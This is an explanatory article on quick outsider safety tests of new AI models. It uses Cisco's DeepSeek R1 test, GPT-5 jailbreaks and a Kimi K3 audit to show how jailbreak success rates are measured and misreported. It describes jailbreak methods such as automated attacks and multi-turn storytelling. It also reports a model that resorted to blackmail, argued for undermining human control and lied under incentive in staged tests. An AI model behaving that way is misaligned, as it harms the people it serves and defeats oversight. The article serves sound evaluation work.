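# Quick outsider safety tests of newly launched AI models: where they go wrong and how to make them credible

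## What a quick outsider test is and how it produces a number

A quick outsider test is a safety test of a newly released AI model that people outside the developer run in hours or days, with only the access available to the public. Most such tests concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text in reply to a typed request, or prompt. Developers train these models to refuse requests for things like malware or poison recipes, and many also add filters. The outsider tries to get past these protections and usually publishes the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered.

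Inspectors test shops in a similar way by sending in an underage teenager to see whether the staff will sell them alcohol. This is called a test purchase, and most terms used in model testing have a counterpart in it.

On 31 January 2025, the networking company Cisco published one of the best-known quick tests, which its researchers had run with the University of Pennsylvania. It tested R1, a model that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released less than two weeks earlier. R1 worked through a problem step by step before answering, and it seemed to match far more expensive American rivals. It failed on all 50 harmful requests in the test. Newer models have since replaced R1 and everything Cisco compared it with, so the figures are out of date, but the test is still a useful example because it has all the usual parts and several of the usual gaps.

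### Who tests new models, and what they can reach

Security firms do much of this work. Kela, a threat-intelligence company, published an attack on R1 days before Cisco did (Fortune, 2025). At least two more firms, Adversa AI and Enkrypt AI, tested the model at around the same time. University groups, journalists and research organisations also run these tests. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that this Chinese model complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests and with up to 99.4% under attack.

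Outsiders can access a new model in up to three ways. The consumer app is the chatbot that ordinary users see. The API (application programming interface) is a paid connection through which the tester's own program can send thousands of prompts and collect the replies, often with some control over the settings. Some developers also let anyone download the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, which a tester can then run on rented machines. DeepSeek offered R1 in all three forms. The choice matters because the app includes the developer's instructions and filters, which the downloaded weights lack.

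Much about a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, is hidden from outside testers. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into black-box (sending prompts and reading outputs), grey-box (a limited view of the model's internals) and white-box (full access, including the ability to retrain the model). The public gets only black-box access, so a tester can see a refusal but not whether the model or a filter produced it, and knows little about the model's training or the developer's own results. Charnock and colleagues add that a commercial product's guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage caps can keep a tester from collecting enough outputs for a reliable statistic.

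Evaluators who negotiate their access may do no better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third parties often get only a black-box API, at the developer's discretion. Governments can get more. Britain's AI Security Institute ran the tests in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, which nobody with an ordinary account can arrange for a closed model. The institute warns that the results do not reflect public deployment.

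### What the tests are good for, and what testers gain

The obvious merit is speed. Two security firms reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 within about 24 hours of its launch in August 2025, and one of them had needed two days to break xAI's Grok-4, according to SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' for Enterprise*. Companies decide in those first days whether to build on a model, and a rough answer then may be more useful than a careful one months later. Official evaluators do not always get much longer. Charnock and colleagues note that two of them had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

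The other merit is independence. The developer did not choose the tester, cannot pick out the flattering runs and has no veto over publication.

Testers who are independent of the developer can still have a commercial interest in the results, and many sell products to fix the problems they find. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) is the clearest example. The firm ran more than 1,000 attacks on GPT-5 in three set-ups: with no system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), with a basic one, and with one hardened by SPLX's own product. The post recommends the firm's guardrails and ends with an offer of a free scan. It also credits the hardened prompt with bringing GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", but in SPLX's own table that prompt scored higher than the basic one on security and "business alignment", lower on safety, and lower overall (55 against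 57).

Cisco was in a similar position. Its post urges companies to use third-party guardrails and likens the test method to the one in AI Defense, a Cisco product. A tester with something to sell gains from a high failure rate, so a reader should look hardest at the choices that could have pushed the rate up. Cisco's commercial interest doesn't make its result wrong, and later tests of DeepSeek models by the US government's CAISI (as reported by NIST) and by FAR.AI in *Security Stress Test* also found weak safeguards.

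### The steps from claim to report

Those choices come in a fairly fixed order: claim, configuration, requests, attempts, judge, score, report. Much of this breakdown comes from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), which formally sets out what such a number consists of.

An existence proof shows that a failure can happen at least once. For example, one receipt for vodka sold to a fifteen-year-old shows that a shop can sell alcohol to a minor. A rate estimate states how often a failure happens over a stated set of requests, attempts and settings, for example that shops in a town sell alcohol to minors on one visit in five. Cisco asked the broader question of how safe R1 was compared with other leading models.

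**Configuration** is everything besides the prompt that shapes an output: the access route, the model version, the system prompt, and any tools and filters. In a test purchase, it would be the branch, the clerk and the hour of the day. One setting is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and so how much its answers to the same prompt vary. Another component is the safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that blocks or reroutes risky requests and outputs.

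Cisco set the temperature to 0, so that the same prompt should give the same output each time. It is doubtful that Cisco could do this for o1, because the same team's follow-up paper, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025), mentions that o1 did not allow a temperature of 0 when the team ran its experiments. Cisco's post omits the access route, the system prompt and the size of R1 tested. DeepSeek had released small versions of R1 alongside the full one, and a reader asked in the comments which size the team had used.

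**Requests.** A base prompt is the plain harmful request behind a test item, before anyone disguises it. Cisco took its base prompts from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection with 400 text requests in seven categories, from cybercrime to harassment. Some ask for a message to persuade a particular person of a conspiracy theory. Cisco drew 50 requests at random and reported that they covered six categories. Its post does not explain the missing category, but it may be copyright, because the follow-up paper sampled only from HarmBench's "standard" requests, which exclude copyright.

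A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though testers differ on how many count as "most". Cisco used an automated attack, in which a program makes the jailbreak attempts instead of a person typing them. The whole test cost less than $50.

The post doesn't give the number of attempts per request, which in the follow-up paper is up to 240. The number matters because two different statistics go by the same name. The one-shot rate is the share of requests on which the model fails when each is tried once, as when the teenager visits every shop once. The best-of-K rate is the share on which the model fails at least once in K attempts, so a shop visited ten times counts as a failure if it sold on any visit. In one of the follow-up paper's comparisons,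 GPT-4o failed on 34% of requests when the team sent one prepared prompt for each, and on 94% when they sent the whole batch.

The **judge** is the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a safety failure. When a shop is tested for selling alcohol to minors, the inspector has this job, and must decide, for example, whether a sale was illegal if the teenager walks out with alcohol-free beer. Two numbers describe how good a judge is. The true positive rate is the share of real failures it marks as failures, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs it marks as failures. An inspector who catches 18 of 20 illegal sales and wrongly flags 4 of 80 lawful ones has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

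Cisco's post describes grading in a single sentence. The team used "automatic methods for refusal detection", with human oversight to verify jailbreaks. A refusal detector can establish that the model did not decline, but not that its answer was dangerous. The post does not name the tool, give its error rates or say how many outputs a person read. The follow-up paper gives more detail. For that work, the team used HarmBench's own judge, a language model that accepts only detailed, relevant answers, and checked every apparent jailbreak by hand. That judge still accepts computer code with errors in it. It also does not measure counterfactual uplift, which is how much more a person could do with the output than with tools and information already available to them.

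**Score.** The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the judge found a safety failure, like the share of shops that sold. Take N requests, and let J(i, k) be 1 if the judge marks attempt k at request i as a failure and 0 if not. Then:

- one-shot rate = (1/N) × the sum over all requests of J(i, 1)
- best-of-K rate = (1/N) × the sum over all requests of the largest of J(i, 1), …, J(i, K)

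Cisco defined its rate as the percentage of requests "for which jailbreaks were found", which makes it a best-of-K rate, but Cisco did not report K. Mazeika and colleagues had defined theirs as the percentage of individual test cases that succeed. The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose that each of 50 requests gets 240 attempts and exactly one attempt at each request works. The model's failure rate is 100% by Cisco's definition, but counted by attempt it is 50 in 12,000, or about 0.4%. R1 was surely much easier to break than that, given how readily other firms managed it, but Cisco's published figure would be the same either way.

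The table shows the main results next to those in the follow-up paper. According to a Cisco (2025) roundup a few weeks later, that paper expands on the January post.

| Model | Cisco's post, January 2025 | Follow-up paper, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 96% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36% | 36% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% | 56% |

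R1 failed on all 50 requests and Llama on 48, while the middling scores have a wide margin of error. The score for o1-preview more than doubled in the follow-up paper, and the other three stayed the same. The follow-up paper resent each prompt that o1 blocked up to three times before accepting the refusal. This could account for some of the rise if the January run did not resend blocked prompts, which the post also leaves unclear.

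Cisco's summary said that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt". Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an 'F' in Safety From Researchers* said R1 fell for "all 50 attempts". Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* gave it zero out of 50, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reported much the same. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* said every jailbreak attempt had succeeded, which Cisco had not reported. Cisco counted the requests that R1 complied with at some point, and it never published the number of attempts.

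Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, also narrowed the comparison. It set R1 beside only o1-preview, which had an attack success rate of 26%, and this made the Chinese model look like an outlier. Gizmodo also reported Llama's 96%. That result weakens Cisco's explanation that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised its safety, because Meta trained Llama by more conventional and much more expensive methods and it did almost as badly. In any case, the test compared finished models, so it could not isolate the effect of training.

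Cisco now runs larger tests. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) put 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models. They state that their results do not describe deployed products with system prompts and filters.

### Where the common weaknesses enter

- At the claim, a tester shows that a failure can happen, and readers take it for a statement of how often it does.
- At the configuration, the tester leaves the settings unrecorded or picks ones that ordinary users never meet.
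- Among the requests are some that would do little harm if a model answered them.
- At the attempts, the sample is too small for the conclusion, or some models get more tries than others.
- The judge mistakes harmless outputs for failures or misses real ones, and nobody has measured how often.
- At the score, an answer counts in full even if it would help nobody who already has a search engine.
- At the report, the tester withholds the prompts and prevents others from checking the result, or publishes them and hands out a working attack.
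- Also at the report, a single figure goes out without a comparison with other tests of the same model.

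## Decide whether the test shows that a failure can happen or how often it does

Before sending any prompts, testers should decide whether they want to show that the model can fail, how often it fails, or how its safety compares with another model's.

One output is enough to show that a failure can happen, as long as somebody has checked that the output is harmful and came from the model in question. It doesn't matter how many attempts the tester made first, or whether they picked the request because it seemed likely to produce a failure.

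To measure how often a model fails, testers have to fix a set of requests, the number of attempts at each and the rule for counting a failure, and then report every attempt, including those where the model refused. To rank two models, they have to test both in the same way.

Testers who set out to show a single failure can rarely calculate a failure rate afterwards, because they won't have kept the right records. Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to check some published comparisons of jailbreaks, but the logged data weren't detailed enough, so they had to run their own experiments.

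### What a single failure can refute

One receipt for alcohol sold to a minor disproves a shop's promise that it never makes such sales, but it is only weak evidence against a promise that they are rare, because a shop that rarely makes them will still have some receipts.

How much readers can learn about a model's failure rate from one published failure depends on how many attempts the tester made, which a screenshot of the failure doesn't show. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives in to at most 1 in 1,000 jailbreak attempts of a certain kind, and a tester publishes one failure. If that was the tester's only attempt, and a typical one, it casts serious doubt on the claim, because a failure had at most a 0.1% chance of turning up. If the tester made 700 attempts and published the one that worked, the failure is consistent with the claim, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have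 given about even odds of at least one failure.

A claim that failures have become rarer is even harder to refute with one example. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares an August and an October version of GPT-5 on the same jailbreak test. On prompts about illicit activity and non-violent crime, the share of outputs that OpenAI's automated graders found unsafe fell from 7.4% to 4.3%. Getting a bomb recipe out of the October version would not contradict this, because the graders still found some of its outputs unsafe. To overturn the finding, an outsider would need to run both versions on the same requests and see no drop. A better objection than a single example is that the test uses known jailbreaks, and progress against those may not carry over to new attacks.

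### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use an imaginary clinical trial to explain the difference between a score and a claim. Doctors give some patients a new treatment and the others standard care. After three years, 65% of the first group are alive, against 40% of the second. These figures describe only the people in the trial. Concluding that other patients would also do better is an inference that depends on how many people took part and whether they resemble patients outside the trial. Calling the new treatment superior also requires a value judgement that three-year survival is the right measure and that side effects and cost don't outweigh the gain.

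Jailbreak researchers have published comparisons of success rates that were measured in different ways, which is like a medical study comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues analyze, a team reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The team had used the most promising of 392 outputs for each request when testing its own attack, but only a single output when testing the rival.

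A success rate is an estimate, and the thing it estimates (the estimand, in statistics) is a probability. Three choices define that probability, and Chouldechova and colleagues group them under the name of a threat model:

- the success criteria, s, which lay down exactly which outputs count as failures
- the distribution of requests, D, which is the whole population of harmful requests that the claim is about
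- the conditions, C, which cover what the attacker has to work with, such as access, information and the number of tries

For an attacker who gets one try, the probability is

α = Pr[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D

where L(P) is the model's output for request P, and s equals 1 if that output counts as a failure. If the attacker gets K tries, α becomes the best-of-K equivalent. Two other choices change α without changing its name. The attacker may use one technique for every request or build a new one for each, and may have tuned the attack on the very requests in the test or on other ones. Researchers call all of these numbers "attack success rate".

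In a real test, a judge stands in for s and a list of perhaps 50 requests stands in for D, and either substitute can make the score differ from α. Even a perfect estimate can be worthless if failure is badly defined. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a failure as any output that contains the word "hibiscus", which a tester could count very precisely without learning anything about safety.

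Cisco reported a figure of 100% for DeepSeek's R1 but not the number of tries, so nobody outside the team can tell which probability the figure estimates.

Measuring two models in the same way therefore means matching s, D and C, and running the same script on both doesn't guarantee that. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a developer that trains its new model on the questions in a public test. Comparing the new model with the old one on that test is then useless, even though the script is identical. Conversely, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs separate procedures in English and French to measure the same thing.

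Testers often want only to find examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such examples valuable even if nobody counts them. Their criticism applies once somebody turns the examples into a percentage and compares it with another. A tester with one day and one convincing example of a failure can therefore publish a sound result, provided that the write-up claims only that the failure can happen.

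### One failure each: the GPT-5 tests of August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The next day NeuralTrust, a Barcelona company that sells AI security products, published a jailbreak of it. On 11 August the security company Tenable (2025) published another, which it said it had achieved within 24 hours of the release. Both firms got instructions for making a Molotov cocktail using only public access to the model. NeuralTrust's conversation took three messages and Tenable's four, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*.

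The NeuralTrust write-up *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025) is fairly careful about what it shows. Jordà explains that the team picked one objective "to validate feasibility" and calls the results qualitative. The results table has a single row, with the outcome "Successful instance observed", which shows that the failure can happen. A few lines later, though, Jordà writes that the approach "increased the likelihood" of the model moving towards the goal. This is a claim about rates, and the post has no counts to support it.

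Tenable was less careful. It concluded from one success that misusing the model "isn't that complicated", and then recommended its own product. The success took four messages, but Tenable doesn't mention how many other conversations failed. Succeeding in four messages on the first try would be much stronger evidence that misuse is easy than doing so on the fortieth.

Neither firm refuted OpenAI's claims about GPT-5's general resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on launch day, reports that 2.2% to 6.6% of the fast everyday model's (gpt-5-main) outputs were unsafe when requests were wrapped in known jailbreaks, depending on the category. NeuralTrust tested "gpt-5-chat", which is probably the same model under another name. Anyone who had read those results would have expected a determined tester to get a recipe like this eventually.

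SPLX's test from the same few days was at least an attempt at a rate, though its scores swung widely with the system prompt.

Some of the headlines were accurate. Techzine's *GPT-5 jailbroken within 24 hours* reports only that the jailbreak happened. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) does the same, although the time taken is an odd thing to measure. SecurityWeek went further. Its headline included "with ease", and its article compared GPT-5's jailbreak "in 24 hours" with Grok-4's two days.

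### What time to first break measures

The two times in that last comparison depend at least as much on the testers as on the models, so they don't support the conclusion readers will probably draw, that GPT-5 was about half as hard to break as Grok-4.

NeuralTrust already had a method when it started work on GPT-5. Jordà describes the attack as an adaptation of the one the firm had used on Grok-4 a month earlier, and NeuralTrust had published the underlying technique in June. Tenable used a version of an attack that Microsoft researchers had published in April 2024. Counting the time from launch leaves out this earlier work. If Grok-4 had come out after GPT-5, it might well have been the model that "fell in 24 hours".

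Elapsed time also includes hours when nobody is testing. Neither firm reported how many hours it worked on GPT-5, so "24 hours" could mean anything from twenty minutes of testing to a whole team working through the night.

The time to the first break also depends on how many people are trying. Suppose that one team would need ten days on average to break a certain model, with the same chance of success in every hour. Ten such teams working separately would produce the first break after one day on average, and forty would produce it after six hours, even though the model is equally strong in each case. A famous model attracts more testers than an obscure one, so it will tend to be broken sooner even if the safeguards are identical. Teams that fail on the first day also don't publicize that result.

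NeuralTrust's older test produced success rates as well as its two-day headline. *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) reports rates of 67%, 50% and 30% for three kinds of harmful instructions. A claim about frequency needs rates like these, but Pignati doesn't say how many attempts they are based on, so 67% could mean two out of three. SecurityWeek reminded readers in its report on the test that no jailbreak works every time.

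Time can be a reasonable measure if testers count the working time of expert attackers, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does. The report sets a demanding standard for success, a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. For requests about biological misuse, the team needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later. The UK government's press release for the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

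The arithmetic is right, but the comparison rests on two systems and one team of attackers. The ten-minute break also used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour one required a new attack, so some of the gap reflects what other people had already published. Xander Davies, who works on these tests at the institute, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). He also reports that one model took his team about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. That difference explains a good deal of the confusion around launches. The developer publishes strong results for the category it has defended most heavily, and within hours people post harmful outputs from categories it has defended much less.

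A stricter method uses a fixed list of attacks instead of a clock. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tries a set of attack strategies on each harmful request in order, up to a limit, and records either the position of the first one that works or that none worked within the limit. This is survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

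Leaving out those unbroken cases can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a test tries up to ten strategies on each of four requests. Model A gives in on all four, at strategies 2, 2, 3 and 5. Model B gives in on one request at the first strategy and holds out on the other three. If only the successful breaks are counted, the average number of strategies needed is 3 for A and 1 for B. This makes B look weaker, although it resisted all ten strategies on three of the four requests.

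Other researchers have looked for a better unit than time. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) uses the "work factor", a term from older computer security for the computing effort needed to break a system. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses the attacker's expected spending in dollars, and lists "more than $14,200" for models that its tests did not break. A firm with only one day probably can't measure either, but it can take a few minutes to write down the hours it worked, the number of conversations it tried and the methods it brought along.

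### Did 5,000 hours of red teaming miss something?

SC Media's article on the quick breaks also cited OpenAI's report that more than 400 outside testers had spent over 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5 before its release. If two firms could break the model in a day, readers may reasonably ask what the earlier testing had accomplished.

For one thing, OpenAI states that the testing hours went into gpt-5-thinking, the slower version that reasons before it answers, while NeuralTrust attacked a different model, gpt-5-chat. Tenable identifies its target only as GPT-5. In ChatGPT an automatic router picks the model for each message, so Tenable may not have known which one it had broken.

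The testers also found plenty of failures:

- Nineteen testers with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours on the API and reported 46 potential jailbreaks, roughly one for every eight hours of work. OpenAI judged that three of the 46 contained information of practical use for a biological weapon, and that its output monitor would have blocked those.
- Participants on the platform of Gray Swan, a company that runs jailbreaking competitions, made 28,367 attempts on ten biological-weapons tasks and succeeded 277 times, a rate of 0.98%.
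- The UK AI Security Institute, with inside information about the safeguards, found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI said that it was patching it.

The 0.98% is a rate per attempt. Counting the same 277 successes per task, as Cisco did for R1, could give a failure rate of 100%.

The topics also included violent attacks, so a Molotov cocktail was in scope. But the campaign on attack planning was designed to compare two models. Its 25 testers, with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement, talked to gpt-5-thinking and an older model, o3, side by side without knowing which was which. They rated gpt-5-thinking as safer 65% of the time, but it could get that result and still fail many times.

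So the two sets of findings are compatible, and OpenAI never offered the 5,000 hours as proof that nothing was left to find. The figure, a bit like "24 hours", measures how much work people did. Neither it nor the time to first break is a safety score.

Microsoft's testers, who also examined gpt-5-thinking before release, concluded that attacks spread over several messages "may occasionally succeed" but need "a high degree of effort". Tenable needed four messages. If it sent them to gpt-5-thinking and succeeded on the first try, Microsoft's conclusion looks too reassuring. If it sent them to the fast model, or succeeded only after fifty failed conversations, the two findings don't conflict. Tenable could have added a sentence to its post saying which model it tested and how many attempts it made.

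### When one failure is enough

Some people will argue that if a model could help somebody cause a mass-casualty attack, even one failure is too many, so it hardly matters whether the rate is 1% or 0.01%.

A single verified counterexample can disprove an absolute claim. OpenAI made one such claim about GPT-5 when it said that, with its safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" through the biological routes it had considered. A recipe for a Molotov cocktail is not a counterexample, because it comes from another domain and the harm is far smaller. Even a dangerous answer about biology would be only part of one, since OpenAI expects severe misuse to take weeks or months of probing. OpenAI also concedes later in the same document that people may discover new universal jailbreaks after release.

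Whether a single failure shows a serious problem depends mostly on whether an attacker can reuse it. Davies distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which reliably produce accurate help throughout a long project, from one-off cases where a model said something awful. One demonstration of a universal jailbreak is enough to show a serious problem, but a single bad output is serious only if it gives the attacker most of what they need, which few outputs do.

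How often an attack works matters when failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. On Gray Swan's platform, the safeguards blocked people trying to jailbreak GPT-5 once every four messages on average, and OpenAI says it bans users who keep asking for biological-weapons material. An attack that works once in a hundred tries is little use to someone who may be banned long before the hundredth.

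The argument that one failure is enough is much stronger for models with downloadable weights. The attacker runs the model privately, with no account to lose and no limit on retries, and the developer can't patch copies that people already have. A technique that works once in a hundred tries can still be useful, because the attacker can leave it running overnight.

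## Choose the configuration and record it

Once testers know what they want to show, they have to decide which system to test, because a name like GPT-5 or Claude Fable 5 covers several. These include the developer's own app and API. If a model's weights are public, third-party hosts may also run it and sell access to it, with their own choice of filters and settings.

An outsider's result can depend on whether they test a model through the API or the company's app. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an automated "user" hold long conversations with the model about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model behaved appropriately from start to finish in 58% of conversations through the API with no system prompt, and in 96% with the set-up of claude.ai, the company's chatbot.

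### What differs between an app, an API and a host

| Layer | How it differs by route | Usual effect on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer writes one for the app; API customers write their own or none | A prompt with safety instructions usually lowers it |
| Safeguard classifiers | Often active in the app and the developer's API; a third-party host may run none | Lower it, but also block harmless requests |
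| Routing to another model | Often automatic in an app; API customers may have to switch it on | Depends on how safe the other model is |
| Reasoning effort | The app has a default; API customers can often set it | Varies from model to model |
| Tools | Apps often include web search; API customers add their own | Tend to raise it, because the model can act as well as write |
| Memory | Some apps carry details over from earlier chats; API requests usually start fresh | Unpredictable |
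| Version | The developer can change the app at any time; an API may offer dated versions | Often falls after a patch, but can rise |
| Compressed weights | A host may store the weights less precisely to save money | Unpredictable |

The system prompt probably caused most of the gap in the self-harm test. Before launch, Anthropic had rewritten the claude.ai prompt to correct specific faults, such as the model's tendency to suggest substitutes for self-harm. The classifiers can't have contributed much. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights without the extra safeguards, and it scored 54% through the API, about the same as Fable 5.

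A system prompt doesn't always make the app safer than the API, though. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5's score rose from 88% through the API to 96% in claude.ai, but the score of Sonnet 4.6, an older Anthropic model, fell from 92% to 85%. Sonnet 4.6's drop is about as large as the two margins of error combined, so it may be partly chance.

Classifiers can make a model look more cautious than it is. *RefusalBench*, a May 2026 comparison of 19 models, found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts about biological research. Almost all (99.8%) of the refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same safety-policy code. The researchers therefore attributed the difference to the access route, not the weights.

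Reasoning effort, or how long a model reasons before it answers, can raise or lower the failure rate. Extra reasoning gives a model more chance to detect a harmful request, but it can also improve a harmful answer. If the user can see the reasoning, it can itself be a failure. Anthropic found that summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning sometimes contained sensitive material that the final answer correctly left out, including in a few child-safety tests. Two testers could get different failure rates from the same outputs if only one of them graded the summaries.

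A model that can browse may read a web page with planted instructions, in which case the result partly reflects the page. An app that remembers earlier chats may treat the fiftieth attempt differently from the first, so testers should turn memory off unless they want to study it.

### GPT-5 under three system prompts

SPLX tested GPT-5 in three set-ups and describes only one difference between them, the system prompt. The scores below are out of 100, and higher is better, unlike with attack success rates.

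| System prompt | GPT-5 overall | GPT-5 security | GPT-5 safety | GPT-5 business alignment | GPT-4o overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 2 | 14 | 2 | 29 |
| Basic | 57 | 43 | 57 | 43 | 81 |
| Hardened by SPLX | 55 | 55 | 52 | 67 | 97 |

SPLX wrote that GPT-5's "raw model is nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box". This describes the top row, where the model had no system prompt. SecurityWeek's headline kept "nearly unusable" but left out "raw", so readers could easily have taken it as a verdict on GPT-5 in general. SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025) specified that the score of 11 was the result without a system prompt.

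Part of that score is close to meaningless. SPLX's "business alignment" category includes refusing tasks outside the company's field and not promoting its competitors. A model with no system prompt has no information about which company it is serving, so it can hardly do either. GPT-4o, which SPLX considered the more robust model, scored 0 in this category without a system prompt.

The safety score of 14 is a fairer criticism. A developer who connects GPT-5 to a product without writing any instructions gets something like the system in the top row, and some developers probably do this. Most companies would at least tell a customer-service bot what it is for, so the middle row's score of 57 is a better guide for them. That score isn't reassuring either, but it is too high to call the model nearly unusable.

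The basic system prompt also closed most of the security gap between the two models. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o scored 82 and GPT-5 scored 2. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o fell to 52 and GPT-5 rose to 43.

SPLX never prints the basic prompt, which it describes both as a generic safety layer and as OpenAI's own, so nobody can repeat that run. It also doesn't explain how it combined the category scores. Its overall scores put the hardened prompt slightly behind the basic one, but a plain average of its four categories, including one for hallucination and trustworthiness, would put the hardened prompt ahead by 69 to 61.

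### Kimi K3 on two services

A more recent test produced even larger differences. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. Two weeks later, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) reported results for two configurations. One was Moonshot's service, with reasoning on and the company's filter active. The other was the official weights hosted by the American company Together, with reasoning off and no filter.

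| Test | Moonshot's service | Together's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment: the model resorts to blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Persuasion: it argues for undermining human control | 7% | 95% |
| Persuasion: it argues for something plainly harmful | 0% | 58% |
| Honesty score when it has a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |

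The range of 22–26% comes from two automated graders that disagreed on a few of the 100 runs. GPT-4o used blackmail in 13% of runs in the same audit, so K3 looks safer than GPT-4o on one service and more dangerous on the other.

The last two rows show that Moonshot's service, with its filter, also refused most harmless requests, often by returning an empty output. Anyone who looked only at unsafe requests would wrongly conclude that the service was better at spotting danger. Agarwal attributes Moonshot's figures to the filter and uses those from Together's servers for the model.

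Agarwal calls the results from Moonshot's service a lower bound on misbehaviour, arguing that the filter and the reasoning both suppress bad behaviour that the same weights would show without them. The results from Together's servers are not an upper bound, because the model couldn't reason there and Agarwal sent single prompts at default settings without trying to elicit the worst behaviour.

This makes sense if the question is what somebody could do with K3's weights, since anyone with enough hardware can run them without Moonshot's filter. For a customer of Moonshot's own service, 4% is the estimate for that service in that scenario, not a lower bound, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 10%. The argument also requires that reasoning makes K3 behave better, which Agarwal didn't test separately.

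The host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed at once, so the audit can't show which caused the gaps. Agarwal attributes the differences in blackmail and honesty to reasoning. That may be right, but one more run, on Together's servers with reasoning switched on, would have separated the effect of reasoning from the effects of the host and the filter. Testers who have time for only two configurations learn more if they change only one thing between them.

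A script that marks every empty output as a refusal makes a model look careful, but blocked outputs can also make it look ignorant if the script marks them as wrong answers. Agarwal also gave the models a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 26% right. A filter had blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, and the model got 65% of the rest right.

### When another model answers

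A tester of Fable 5 can end up grading the wrong model. When Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026, the company said classifiers would screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, would answer flagged requests instead, and users would see a notice. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Safety testers should expect it far more often, because they send the kind of request the classifiers screen for.

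Anthropic's system card sets out what happens to a flagged request on each route:

- In the apps, Opus 4.8 answers, and a notice tells the user which model it was.
- In the API, nothing answers by default. The customer gets a refusal with a reason code, and can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.
- In some other Anthropic products the switch is automatic, and the software records it as an event. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the programming tool Claude Code put this in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to find out which model had done each task.

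Anthropic didn't hide these switches, although a script that saves only the text of each answer will miss them. It did briefly hide another safeguard. When a request concerned building frontier AI models, the company limited Fable 5's effectiveness without telling the user or switching models, as the original system card stated (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). After an outcry, it told Fortune on 10 June that, starting that week, these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. It revised the system card the next day. A test of help with AI development from that first week could therefore contain deliberately weakened answers that weren't marked.

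Suppose a tester sends Fable 5 100 harmful hacking requests. The classifiers flag 80 of them, and Fable 5 handles the other 20 safely. If the 80 flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, it fails on 8 of them.

| Outcome | API with default settings | App, or API with fallback on |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 handles the request safely | 20 | 20 |
| The classifier blocks it and no model answers | 80 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 handles it safely | 0 | 72 |
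| Opus 4.8 fails | 0 | 8 |
| **Failure rate** | **0%** | **8%** |

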